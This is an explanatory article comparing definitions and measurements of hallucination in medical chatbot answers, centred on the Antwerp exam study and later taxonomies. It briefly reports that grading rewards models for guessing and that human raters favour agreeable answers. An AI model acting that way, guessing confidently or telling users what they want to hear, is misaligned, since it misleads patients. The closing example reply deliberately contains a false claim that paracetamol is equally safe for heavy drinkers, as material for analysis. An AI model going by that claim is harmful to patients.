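# Hallucination in medical chatbot answers: how it is defined, how raters identify it, and why reasoning errors and factual errors are hard to separate

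## What is a hallucination, and why does the usual definition fail for a medical chatbot?

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary prose. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text. Researchers loosely define a hallucination as content that a model presents as sound although it is false, unsupported or badly reasoned. They disagree about which of those failings should count, so the same set of answers can yield quite different error rates. The best-known definition comes from work on summarising and translating documents, where researchers can check the output against the original document, but a patient who asks a chatbot a question supplies no such document.

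### How a chatbot comes to state a falsehood

A language model builds its answer piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the question and the answer so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

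P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the question and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer. No term in the product measures whether the answer is true. The probabilities come from patterns in the training text, so true sentences are often probable, but a false sentence in the right style can be even more probable.

There is a statistical reason to expect this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for facts of this sort. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining (the stage in which it learns to imitate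 text) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Some medical facts are probably similar, such as how often a rarely studied drug causes a particular side effect.

Later training could in principle teach a model to reply "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses two further explanations alongside this one. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible input, and the second is evidence that the people whose ratings steer later training prefer answers that agree with them.

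### The definition that most papers start from

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. In its example, the source article reports that the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. A summary that gives the approval year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary stating that China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials contains an extrinsic one, because the article never mentions China.

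The added sentence about China might well be true and still count as a hallucination under this definition. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use the term "factual hallucination" for content that is correct but missing from the document. They collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by different models and one by a journalist, and three annotators each judged every summary. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

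Those systems were weak by present standards and the percentages are out of date, but they help explain why a definition that ignores truth could be mistaken for one about truth. When nine in ten additions are false, treating every addition as suspect causes few errors. This shortcut becomes less accurate as models improve. Even in 2020, the models with the most prior training on general text had the highest share of extrinsic hallucinations that were true.

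### A medical task that comes with a source

The definition works well in clinical note-taking. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used GPT-4 to turn transcripts of medical consultations, most of them mock appointments in primary care, into clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, varying the prompt or the workflow, which produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each sentence with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript held no evidence for it. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors also checked 49,590 transcript sentences for relevant content that the notes had left out.

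They found hallucinations in 191 note sentences, or 1.47%. Of these, 84 were major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Omissions were more common, at 3.45% of transcript sentences, but a smaller share of them was major (16.7%, against 44% for hallucinations). Asgari and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations by type:

| Type of hallucination | What the note does | Sentences |
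|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adds information for which the transcript has no evidence | 82 |
| Negation | Denies a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixes in a topic unrelated to the context | 33 |
| Causality | Gives a cause that the transcript does not support | 20 |

The 1.47% is the share of sentences that were hallucinated. A note averaged about 29 sentences, so this amounts to roughly two hallucinated sentences for every five notes. The figure also averages over good and bad set-ups. One workflow, which first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, produced 54 hallucinations, while a structured prompt without that step produced 9. In one of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and every author worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product supplied the baseline prompts. The percentage is therefore a poor guide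 to how often any particular tool hallucinates today.

The method is still sound for medical records, because a record should contain what happened in the consultation. The doctors never had to decide whether a sentence was medically true. Suppose a note attributes a patient's cough to her blood-pressure tablets, but nobody in the consultation made that connection. The sentence counts as a causality hallucination, even though a cough is a well-known side effect of some of these tablets.

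### An open question has nothing to check against

A pregnant woman might ask a chatbot, "What is the risk of Down syndrome at age 40?" Suppose the chatbot replies that the risk is about 1 in 100, that it rises with the mother's age, and that a blood test can give a better estimate for her pregnancy. All of this is correct, though the figure varies a little between references.

To apply the source-based definition, a rater needs a source, and the only text available is the ten-word question. A question asserts almost nothing, so the reply could contradict it only by misreading it, for instance by giving the figure for age 30. But the question can neither confirm nor refute the reply's claims about the 1 in 100 figure, the effect of age and the blood test. Under this definition, a correct and useful reply therefore contains three extrinsic hallucinations.

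If the figure were changed to 1 in 1,000, the answer would badly mislead her, but the count would still be three out of three. A chatbot could most reliably get a clean score by repeating the question back. The word "nonsensical" in the definition doesn't help either, because "1 in 1,000" makes sense but is wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) says that added information may be acceptable or even required in open-ended dialogue, as long as it introduces no false facts. But a rater cannot tell from the question which facts are false.

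The obvious fix is to use some other text as the source. Ji and colleagues reported that question answering had no standard definition of hallucination and that the literature mostly treated world knowledge as the source. For their own examples, they checked two sample answers against Wikipedia pages. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) likewise extends "extrinsic" to cover statements that neither the supplied context nor an external knowledge base can verify. This gives raters a text to check against, but whether a claim counts as intrinsic, extrinsic or fine then depends on which page they open.

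In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. They accept that a model whose training ended in 2023 may be wrong without hallucinating when it names Tokyo instead of Paris as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This definition is reasonable for studying models but a poor fit for patients, because a chatbot that faithfully reproduces a treatment recommendation from its training data would not be hallucinating even if the recommendation was withdrawn last year. The definition is also hard to apply. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which distinguishes hallucination from factuality in the same way, notes that nobody has generally established that the training data contain the answers to common question-answering benchmarks.

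Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to state what all these versions have in common. An evaluator has to fix a reference world W, which settles what counts as true, a view V, which is the part of W that the model can see, and a policy P for cases where sources conflict. Together these give a truth function T that marks each claim c in an answer y to a question x as true, false or unknown. Then:

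y hallucinates if and only if some claim c in y has T(x, c) = false

For a consultation note, W is the transcript, and the model sees all of it. For the Down syndrome question, the view is empty, but W still exists as the relevant body of medical fact. "1 in 100" is therefore true and "1 in 1,000" is false, which removes the absurd result. However, a claim that W cannot settle is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination, so the formula would miss some of the fabrications in the clinical notes unless the evaluator also stipulates that the transcript is complete.

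The larger difficulty is that somebody has to build the reference W. Liu and colleagues concede that open questions have no single complete reference, and they suggest using a bounded substitute with a fixed version, such as a set of clinical guidelines. A rater then measures agreement with the guidelines, which may differ from the truth. Researchers studying answers without a source have had to choose for themselves what to check them against, as Morreel, Verhoeven and Mathysen (2024) did in *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots* when they tested six chatbots on a Belgian medical exam.

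### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of error

Two terms distinguish these cases. Faithfulness is agreement with a supplied source, and factuality is agreement with what is known about the world. Ji and colleagues adopt this usage from Maynez and colleagues, and warn that other authors treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms mean the same thing.

A text can be faithful to its source without being factual, or the reverse. Suppose a doctor mistakenly tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe in late pregnancy. A note of the consultation that records this advice is faithful but repeats a false claim. If the note silently corrects the advice, it is factual but unfaithful, because it misreports what the doctor said. When a patient asks a chatbot an open question, there is no source to compare the answer with, so raters can judge only whether it is factual and whether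 it addresses the question. The strict terminology of Bang and colleagues treats factuality as separate from hallucination, so the term would exclude much of what worries doctors about chatbots.

An answer can also go wrong in its reasoning. A factual error is a statement that conflicts with the evidence standard, which is the guideline, textbook or other reference that raters check against when there is no source text. "Rickets is caused by a lack of vitamin C" is a factual error, since the usual cause is a lack of vitamin D. A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from what came before it, including wrong arithmetic and self-contradiction. One example is "Each tablet contains 250 mg and you take six a day, so your daily dose is 1,000 mg." A rater can tell from the sentence alone that the total should be 1,500 mg. Anh-Hoang and colleagues make much the same distinction between "factual"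 and "logical" hallucinations, and their example of a logical hallucination is a model outputting a ≠ c after accepting a = b and b = c.

### The quarrel over the word

The word "hallucination" has plenty of critics, many of them in medicine. It entered AI around 2000 through computer vision, where it was a positive term for adding pixels to make a blurred image more useful. It has since come to mean almost any kind of bad output. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and collected 333 definitions, 82 of them from papers on health. They found no consistent meaning, and some of the characteristics listed in the papers contradicted one another.

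Maleki and colleagues also relay two objections to the term that Østergaard and colleagues raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that a hallucination in psychiatry is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. The second is that the metaphor ties a software fault to a symptom of mental illness, which works against efforts to reduce stigma. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) share the worry about stigma in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* and propose "AI misinformation" instead.

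The most popular substitute is probably "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with an invented story, without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a more exact metaphor would improve understanding of the technology. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) also think the term fits chatbot errors better than "hallucination" does. But Maleki and colleagues point out that confabulation is a symptom of dementia and other disorders, so the objection about stigma applies to this term too. They prefer terms such as "fabrication" for invented facts and "hasty generalization" for inferences that go beyond the evidence.

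"Confabulation" also has more than one meaning. The 2024 paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the correct mutation on one run and a neighbouring one on the next. This definition explicitly excludes systematic failures of reasoning, whereas De Boer and colleagues list multi-step reasoning among the conditions under which chatbots confabulate.

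Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace the term "hallucination" now, and the medical literature supports their view. In November 2026, Heydari and Alavi still reported no consensus on the term or how to apply it, in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*. Their definition includes faulty reasoning and fabricated citations as well as false information, so a study that counted only false statements could report a lower hallucination rate for the same answers.

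## How did the Antwerp exam study define and count hallucinations?

In a study published in *PLOS Digital Health* in February 2024, Morreel and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well chatbots would do on a medical exam. They noted that earlier comparisons covered only two or three chatbots and included no hallucination rates. Counting hallucinations was a secondary aim, and they had to write their own definition to do it.

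### The exam and the six chatbots

Medical students at the University of Antwerp, in Belgium, must pass a multiple-choice theory exam before they can qualify as doctors. The 2021 exam had 102 questions. The researchers removed two that needed an image or table and five on theories described only in Dutch, which left 95. They translated these into English with DeepL, a translation program, and corrected only clear mistakes. The questions had never been online, so the chatbots' training text should not have included them.

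In June 2023 the researchers put every question to six chatbots, clearing the conversation each time. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, Bard on Google's PaLM 2, and Bing on GPT-4 with web search. The other three were GPT-4 itself and two versions of Anthropic's first Claude model, Claude+ and the lighter Claude Instant. Bard at first refused 13 of the questions, but answered nine of them when asked to regenerate its draft. All six systems are long out of date, so the study's method now matters more than its ranking.

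Bing and GPT-4 each answered 72 questions correctly (76%). The other four scored between 61% and 67%, and the students who had sat the exam averaged 61%. Of the 23 Bing answers counted as incorrect, 13 were clearly wrong. In the other ten, Bing gave no answer, refused, offered several options or was unclear.

### A definition in two halves

Morreel and colleagues began with a definition from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes hallucination as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". This is nearly the wording of Ji and colleagues, with "untruthful" in place of "unfaithful". Morreel and colleagues wrote that they could not use this definition for their research. They did not explain why, but the likely reason is that there was no source to compare the answers with.

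Under their replacement, an answer contains a hallucination if it has a clear reasoning error or is untruthful "in relation to current evidence based medical literature". (The printed definition omits the word "errors", so that taken literally it condemns "clear reasoning". The slip is already there in the preprint of August 2023, and the surrounding text leaves no doubt about what they meant.)

Although it is called a replacement, the new definition still resembles the old one. Both define hallucination partly as untruthfulness relative to some reference, which the new definition specifies as the medical literature. The new definition also replaces "nonsensical" with reasoning errors, which gives raters something more definite to look for.

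The Antwerp researchers later wrote that no usable definition had existed at the time, but that isn't quite right. A footnote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* defines "open domain" hallucination as confidently giving false information about the world, without reference to any supplied text, and an exam answer could meet that definition. The Antwerp definition covers both false information and bad inferences, while the footnote covers only false information and so might exclude an answer that draws a bad inference from true premises.

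Morreel and colleagues say that spotting a reasoning error takes no medical knowledge, and give the example "the risk is about 1 in 100 (3%)". To detect an untruthful statement, they relied on their own background knowledge and common online resources.

The study's example of an untruthful statement is about anatomy. Several chatbots gave NAVEL, a mnemonic for the structures that lie side by side in the groin: nerve, artery, vein, empty space and lymphatics. The quoted answer applies the letters from medial to lateral (from the midline of the body outwards). The mnemonic is real, but it runs from lateral to medial. The femoral vein lies on the inner side of the artery, so a doctor who trusted the reversed list would look for it on the outer side, where the nerve is. The sentence doesn't contradict itself, and a rater who had never studied anatomy would have no reason to object to it.

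In the published version, Morreel and colleagues added a sentence to this example saying that the chatbots gave the order as lateral to medial, which would make the chatbots right. They presumably swapped the two terms by mistake, since the answer they quote gives the order as medial to lateral.

### Looking for the error in the argument

The chatbots all wrote explanations of varying length rather than just a letter, and the authors checked these explanations for hallucinations. Choosing the wrong option did not in itself count as one. Veronique Verhoeven and Danny Mathysen judged whether each answer contained a hallucination, and Stefan Morreel decided the cases where they disagreed. All three co-wrote the paper, and they do not mention hiding the chatbots' names during the rating.

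It makes sense to judge the chosen option separately from the argument for it, because either can be right when the other is wrong. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations*, a reviewer judged the explanation correct for 46 of 267 incorrect answers and incorrect for 69 of 209 correct ones.

The authors noticed that Bing often went wrong by missing a clue in the patient's story, such as the month in a question about a flu vaccine. They do not specify whether missing a clue counts as a reasoning error if the explanation is otherwise true and consistent.

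Each answer also received a single yes-or-no judgment. An explanation with four false statements counted the same as an explanation with one, and a chatbot that wrote longer explanations had more chances to be marked as hallucinating. Severity did not affect the count either, so a reversed mnemonic and a dangerous piece of advice each added one. The exam's own scoring did account for severity, because 20 of the questions included an option that would endanger the patient, and students lost a point for choosing it.

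### The rates, and which answers the raters read

The Antwerp exam study reports hallucinations in 7% of answers from Bing and GPT-4, rising to 22% for Bard. However, its methods section describes the outcome as the proportion of hallucinations "among the incorrect answers of the best scoring bot". That would produce one figure for one chatbot, based on 23 answers, but the paper gives figures for all six chatbots.

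Arithmetic can settle part of this. One hallucination in 23 answers is 4% and two are 9%, so no whole number of hallucinations gives 7%. Of the six rates, only Bard's could be a share of its incorrect answers (8 of 37). With all 95 answers as the denominator, every rate corresponds to a whole number:

| Chatbot | Reported rate | Answers this implies, out of 95 | Incorrect answers | Share of incorrect answers, if all the hallucinations were there |
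|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 7% | 7 | 23 | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 7 | 23 | 30% |
| Claude+ | 12% | 11 | 31 | 35% |
| ChatGPT | 15% | 14 | 31 | 45% |
| Claude Instant | 19% | 18 | 35 | 51% |
| Bard | 22% | 21 | 37 | 57% |

The denominator was almost certainly 95, which the significance tests also support. Rerunning them on these reconstructed counts gives p = 0.02 for Bing against Claude Instant and a value just above 0.10 for Bing against ChatGPT, which matches what Morreel and colleagues report.

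But it is still unclear which answers the raters read. According to the methods section, Verhoeven and Mathysen read "all incorrect answers". Perhaps they read the 180 incorrect answers from all six chatbots and then divided by 95. Or they may have read all 570 answers, in which case the methods section is wrong. The first interpretation fits the text better, but it has two awkward consequences.

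If the raters read only incorrect answers, the reported hallucination rate would partly measure exam performance, because a chatbot that got more questions wrong would have more answers checked. Bard's rate is three times Bing's over all 95 answers, but less than twice as high as a share of incorrect answers (57% against 30%). By the second measure, the difference between Bing and Bard would only just reach statistical significance, and the difference between Bing and Claude Instant would not (p is about 0.11). Much of Bing's apparent advantage in avoiding hallucinations might come from its higher exam score.

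The other consequence is that a right answer with a faulty argument would never have counted as a hallucination. Such answers made up a third of the correct answers in the Taiwanese exams, by that one reviewer's judgment. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open language models, which anyone can download, on 108 questions from the Spanish exam for specialist training. In between 13% and 38% of their correct answers, the models dismissed one of the other options for a wrong reason. They had to give a reason for every option, which leaves more room for error than a free explanation does.

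If 13% of Bing's 72 correct answers had contained a fault of this sort, there would be about nine more hallucinations, raising the rate from 7% to 17%. At the Taiwanese share, the rate would be 33%. Both shares come from other models and other exams, so neither 17% nor 33% is an estimate for Bing. But the 7% could be far too low if the raters skipped the correct answers. For a student using a chatbot to revise, a bad explanation of a right answer may be harder to notice than a wrong answer.

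### No figure for agreement between the raters

In the paper's section on "interrater variability", the "raters" are the chatbots, and the section reports how far each pair agreed in choosing exam options. It uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The values run from 0.48 (Bing and Bard) to 0.66 (ChatGPT and GPT-4). Morreel and colleagues give no kappa for Verhoeven and Mathysen's judgments of hallucination, and no count of the cases that Morreel had to decide.

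This gap matters because there were so few hallucinations. Reversing two decisions would move Bing's rate to 5% or 9%. Even if every decision was right, Bing's 7 out of 95 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14%. The paper reports confidence intervals for the exam scores but not for the hallucination rates. It does state that no method for detecting hallucinations had been validated at the time of writing.

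Outsiders cannot easily check these judgments because the university will reuse the questions. Morreel and colleagues published a datasheet without the questions and answers, and they offer access to those to anyone who can guarantee to keep them private and away from students.

### The split that the authors dropped

The researchers had planned to report reasoning errors and untruthful statements separately, but they write that they dropped this plan because the two often occurred in the same answer. The rates of 7% to 22% therefore combine both kinds, and readers can't tell from the paper whether Bard's hallucinations were mostly untruthful statements or mostly reasoning errors.

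The explanation is a little puzzling, because raters who could see that an answer contained both kinds of error could presumably tell them apart. They could then have counted answers with a reasoning error only, an untruthful statement only, or both. In the discussion section, the authors make the stronger claim that the distinction "was not feasible". That could mean the raters could not decide which kind of error they were looking at, which is a much more serious problem than finding two errors in one answer. The paper doesn't report how often the overlap occurred or whether the raters disagreed about it.

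One example suggests that they could sometimes make the distinction. For a question on Down syndrome, the paper prints four chatbots' answers with the reasoning errors in bold (the text mentions five chatbots). But a few clear cases do not show that two raters would agree across 180 answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* gives some reason to doubt that they would. In that study, experts tagged problems and helpful content in models' explanations of claims about cancer genetics. Agreement on the individual tags was only 0.30 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters. It rose to 0.44 when the researchers merged all the error tags into one. Those tags were not the Antwerp categories, but this pattern would be expected if people find it easier to notice an error than to say what kind it is.

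In the Antwerp study, merging the two kinds may therefore have made the count more reliable, though less informative.

### What later studies changed

Some later work fixes the weaknesses in the Antwerp study's counting. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, two reviewers checked all 432 responses to questions about heart failure, including those that seemed correct, against a named 2022 guideline and relevant clinical evidence. Their agreement on which responses contained a hallucination was high (kappa 0.84). They found hallucinations in 40 responses, with rates from 5.6% for DeepSeek to 14.8% for Perplexity, each reported with a confidence interval. These rates are similar to the Antwerp ones, but patient questions and exam questions differ too much for a comparison to show whether chatbots have improved.

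Two other papers do not use the Antwerp study's two-part definition. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, which concerns a disease of the hip, counts only factual assertions that sources chosen in advance contradict or fail to support, so a bad inference counts only if it produces such an assertion. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, an exam study like the Antwerp one, defines hallucination as false or fabricated information. It discusses examples of faulty explanations but does not calculate a rate for them.

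Other researchers counted reasoning errors separately from hallucinations. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, one panel of doctors looked for fabrications by comparing responses with medical records, while a second panel sorted diagnostic errors by cause, with "knowledge deficiency" and "inadequate diagnostic reasoning" as separate categories. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, a language model gave each of 253 incorrect exam answers one main label, marking 68 as reasoning errors and only 4 as hallucinations. No clinician validated those labels, but the Antwerp raters would have had to count any clear reasoning error among the 68 as a hallucination too.

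## What do medical studies count as a hallucination today?

Recent medical studies use "hallucination" for anything from an invented reference to an answer that leaves out a warning. Their definitions differ mainly in which faults they count. Some also require that the chatbot sound confident or that the fault could affect a patient's care, so a definition can cover many kinds of fault but still exclude some cases of each.

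### Invented references only

Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, use one of the narrowest definitions of hallucination. They put 20 questions about scabies, a parasitic skin disease, to ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then asked each chatbot for full citations for its answers. A reference counted as hallucinated if it did not exist, or if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. Mistakes in the medical content did not count. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated references divided by the total number of references the chatbot gave.

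ChatGPT-5.2 gave references for every question, and none was hallucinated. The study also scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT-5.2 averaged 4.60 with a standard deviation of 0.50. Those figures imply that eight of its 20 answers scored 4, meaning they had a few small errors or omissions. DeepSeek scored 5 for every answer, but a sixth of the references in one answer and a fifth in another were hallucinated. Someone who saw only the hallucination rates would think ChatGPT-5.2 was more accurate than DeepSeek.

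A chatbot can also avoid hallucinations under this definition by citing nothing. Claude gave no references for ten of the questions and DeepSeek gave none for three, so the statistical comparison covers only nine questions. The paper is also inconsistent about the result. Its abstract and discussion report a higher hallucination rate for DeepSeek, while its results section ranks Claude worst, with rates of up to 25% in a single response.

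### False or unsupported content

Most definitions cover the medical content itself. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps models interpret clinical records. To analyse the errors, the researchers had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning of four models that predicted deaths or diagnosed diseases from hospital records. o3 marked each response yes or no for hallucination, omission and incompleteness.

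Under their rule, a response is free of hallucination only if all its relevant claims are both grounded in the record and medically sound. An invented blood pressure breaks the rule, as does a wrong statement about when a drug is unsafe or a correct guideline that is not in the record. This strict rule suits tasks with a record to check against, but for an open question it would have the same problem as source-based definitions.

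The rule divides reasoning errors between two labels. Unsupported inferences about cause or timing count as hallucinations, while "unjustified leaps" and self-contradictions make a response incomplete. If a model concludes without evidence that a new tablet caused a patient's rash, the error is both an unsupported causal inference and an unjustified leap, so the response could receive either label or both.

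The choice of label could change how models compare. Me-LLaMA, a model trained on medical text, hallucinated in 27.5% of responses, only slightly more than the general-purpose Llama-3.3 at 25.4%. But o3 marked 96.8% of Me-LLaMA's responses as incomplete, compared with 0.3% of Llama-3.3's. If gaps and contradictions in reasoning counted as hallucinations, the difference between the two models' hallucination rates might be much larger. The published figures are not enough to estimate how much larger, because "incomplete" also covers responses that broke off.

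Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, define hallucination in a way that covers the model's reasons more directly. They tested seven models on 80 complex cases from a hospital's heart and chest surgery department. They counted a recommendation or rationale as a hallucination if it conflicted with current guidelines or the facts of the case, so an answer that recommended the right treatment could still contain a hallucination if the model gave a wrong reason for it. Depending on the model, between 6% and 31% of cases contained at least one hallucination. Huang and colleagues compare these rates with 29% to 91% in earlier work, but do not say whether the earlier work counted the same thing.

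### Faults that could change a decision

Kim and colleagues, whose 2025 study of 11 models appears in Heydari and Alavi's review, make harm part of the definition. They count output that is factually wrong, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, "in ways that could alter clinical ...". Like the Antwerp definition, theirs explicitly includes bad reasoning, but it leaves out harmless mistakes that the Antwerp definition counts, such as a wrong date for the discovery of insulin.

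The harm test is harder for raters to apply because they have to predict what a doctor or patient would do with the statement. The prediction also depends on the reader, because a wrong claim about dosing in kidney disease is dangerous for some patients but irrelevant to most.

*Do No Harm?* (2026) also stresses harm, warning that such errors can misguide diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions. But its definition doesn't require harm and covers any fluent output that is factually incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant. *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* likewise includes completely off-topic output among its six types of hallucination, so under either definition a true statement can count as a hallucination if it is off topic.

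### Confident falsehoods only

Some researchers outside medicine count a false statement as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers to general questions, some about health. For HalluScore, one of the competition's two datasets, two annotators labelled 14,059 answers from 17 models. They labelled an unsupported or invented claim a hallucination if the model presented it as fact. If the model hesitated or admitted that it did not know, they labelled a wrong answer an "error" instead.

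In one example, a model was asked when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and it replied "In the year 1945". He did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. The annotators marked the reply as hallucinated. If the model had said it was unsure, the same wrong answer could have counted as an error rather than a hallucination.

Counting only confident errors as hallucinations has some merit. A patient who reads "I'm not sure" has a reason to check, and a definition that treats hedged and confident errors alike gives developers no reason to prefer the hedged ones. However, under the narrower definition, a chatbot that hedged every sentence might never be counted as hallucinating, no matter how bad its advice was.

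The competition's other dataset, HalluTruthQA, has no exemption for hedging. Its annotators read the whole response and marked it as hallucinated if any claim was false, invented, unsupported, misleading or inconsistent with the context. Annotators agreed closely under both definitions, with a Cohen's kappa for the yes-or-no label of at least 0.94 in HalluScore and 0.92 in HalluTruthQA, but they had verified answers to compare with, which makes labeling easier. In HalluTruthQA, kappa fell to 0.86 for broad types of hallucination and 0.80 for finer ones.

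Mixing the definitions may have lowered the detectors' scores. In the part of the competition that tested detectors on new questions, teams trained and tuned their systems on both datasets, but the final test used only HalluScore. The winning system's score on a standard measure of detection, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, fell from 94 in development to 77 in the final test. Alansari and colleagues plausibly attribute such drops to HalluScore's harder questions. But "hallucinated" also had a slightly different meaning in the final test, and the published scores don't show how much each difference contributed.

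*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* calls some of the published definitions of hallucination contradictory. It also mentions the 2024 paper on semantic entropy, which uses "confabulation" in a narrow sense, only for wrong answers that change when the same question is asked again.

### Three categories in 2023, eight in 2026

Some researchers sort bad answers into categories before deciding which of them are hallucinations. An early medical example is *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (2023). Its researchers put questions from five medical datasets to five models, including ChatGPT and two models trained on medical text, and analysed 250 of the answers. They sorted the problematic ones into three categories, each with a presumed cause:

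| Category | Example | Presumed cause | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact inconsistency | The answer denies that Noonan syndrome is inherited, but it is | The model fails to recall the relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Query inconsistency | The question concerns repeat heart operations, and the answer covers only the benefits of a vitamin | The model neither addresses the question nor recalls the right knowledge | Yes |
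| Tangentiality | The question asks how the protein c-Kit affects a membrane in the eye, and the answer describes only the membrane | The model has the knowledge but does not reason further with it | No |

So the only category that the researchers traced to missing reasoning, tangential answers, is the one they did not count as hallucination. This makes some sense, because a tangential answer may contain nothing false. But the scheme has no obvious place for a false answer that results from bad reasoning. If a model has the right dose per kilogram and the right patient weight but multiplies them wrongly, a rater would presumably record a fact inconsistency, which the scheme treats as a failure of recall, even though the model had the right facts.

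The researchers had some evidence that recall matters. In a sample of 100 answers, the problematic ones tended to concern diseases and other topics that appear less often in books. They considered this only suggestive, and it does little to show whether each category has the cause they assigned to it.

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) has a much finer scheme. MedGuard is a model that screens medical answers from other AI systems for safety, legal and ethical problems. Its developers defined eight categories of medical hallucination to help them build training examples:

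| Category | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Misreads the question or its constraints |
| Textual evidence inconsistency | Misreads or contradicts the patient's notes or results |
| Visual evidence error | Misinterprets a medical image or visual report |
| Medical knowledge error | States a wrong medical fact |
| Clinical reasoning error | Draws an invalid inference from evidence that it identified correctly |
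| Fabricated or misattributed evidence | Invents findings or citations, or credits them to the wrong source |
| Critical clinical omission | Leaves out information that a reliable recommendation needs |
| Unsupported assertion | Claims more than the evidence supports |

The scheme is broad, since all eight count as hallucinations. It also separates wrong facts from bad inferences, as the Antwerp researchers had hoped to do. However, it does this by defining a clinical reasoning error only for cases where the model has identified the evidence correctly. If an answer starts from a false premise and then draws an invalid conclusion, the false premise is a knowledge error, but the bad inference doesn't strictly meet the definition of a reasoning error.

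Several categories also overlap. In one of the report's cases, an answer cites American guidance to support giving a statin to a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL. The guidance is real, but it excludes patients above 190. The developers stress that a statin may still be right for this patient and that only the stated basis is wrong. A rater could call this an invalid inference from real evidence, a misattribution or an unsupported assertion. The overlap matters less for building training examples, because whoever plants an error knows what kind it is, while a rater has to work that out from the finished answer.

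### One answer under eleven definitions

Suppose that an adult in Britain asks a chatbot how much paracetamol they can take in a day, and it replies:

> You can take one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times in 24 hours. Paracetamol is sold without a prescription, so the daily limit is 4,000 mg. I'm not certain, but I think it is just as safe for people who drink heavily. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. A pharmacist can tell you whether paracetamol is safe with your other medicines.

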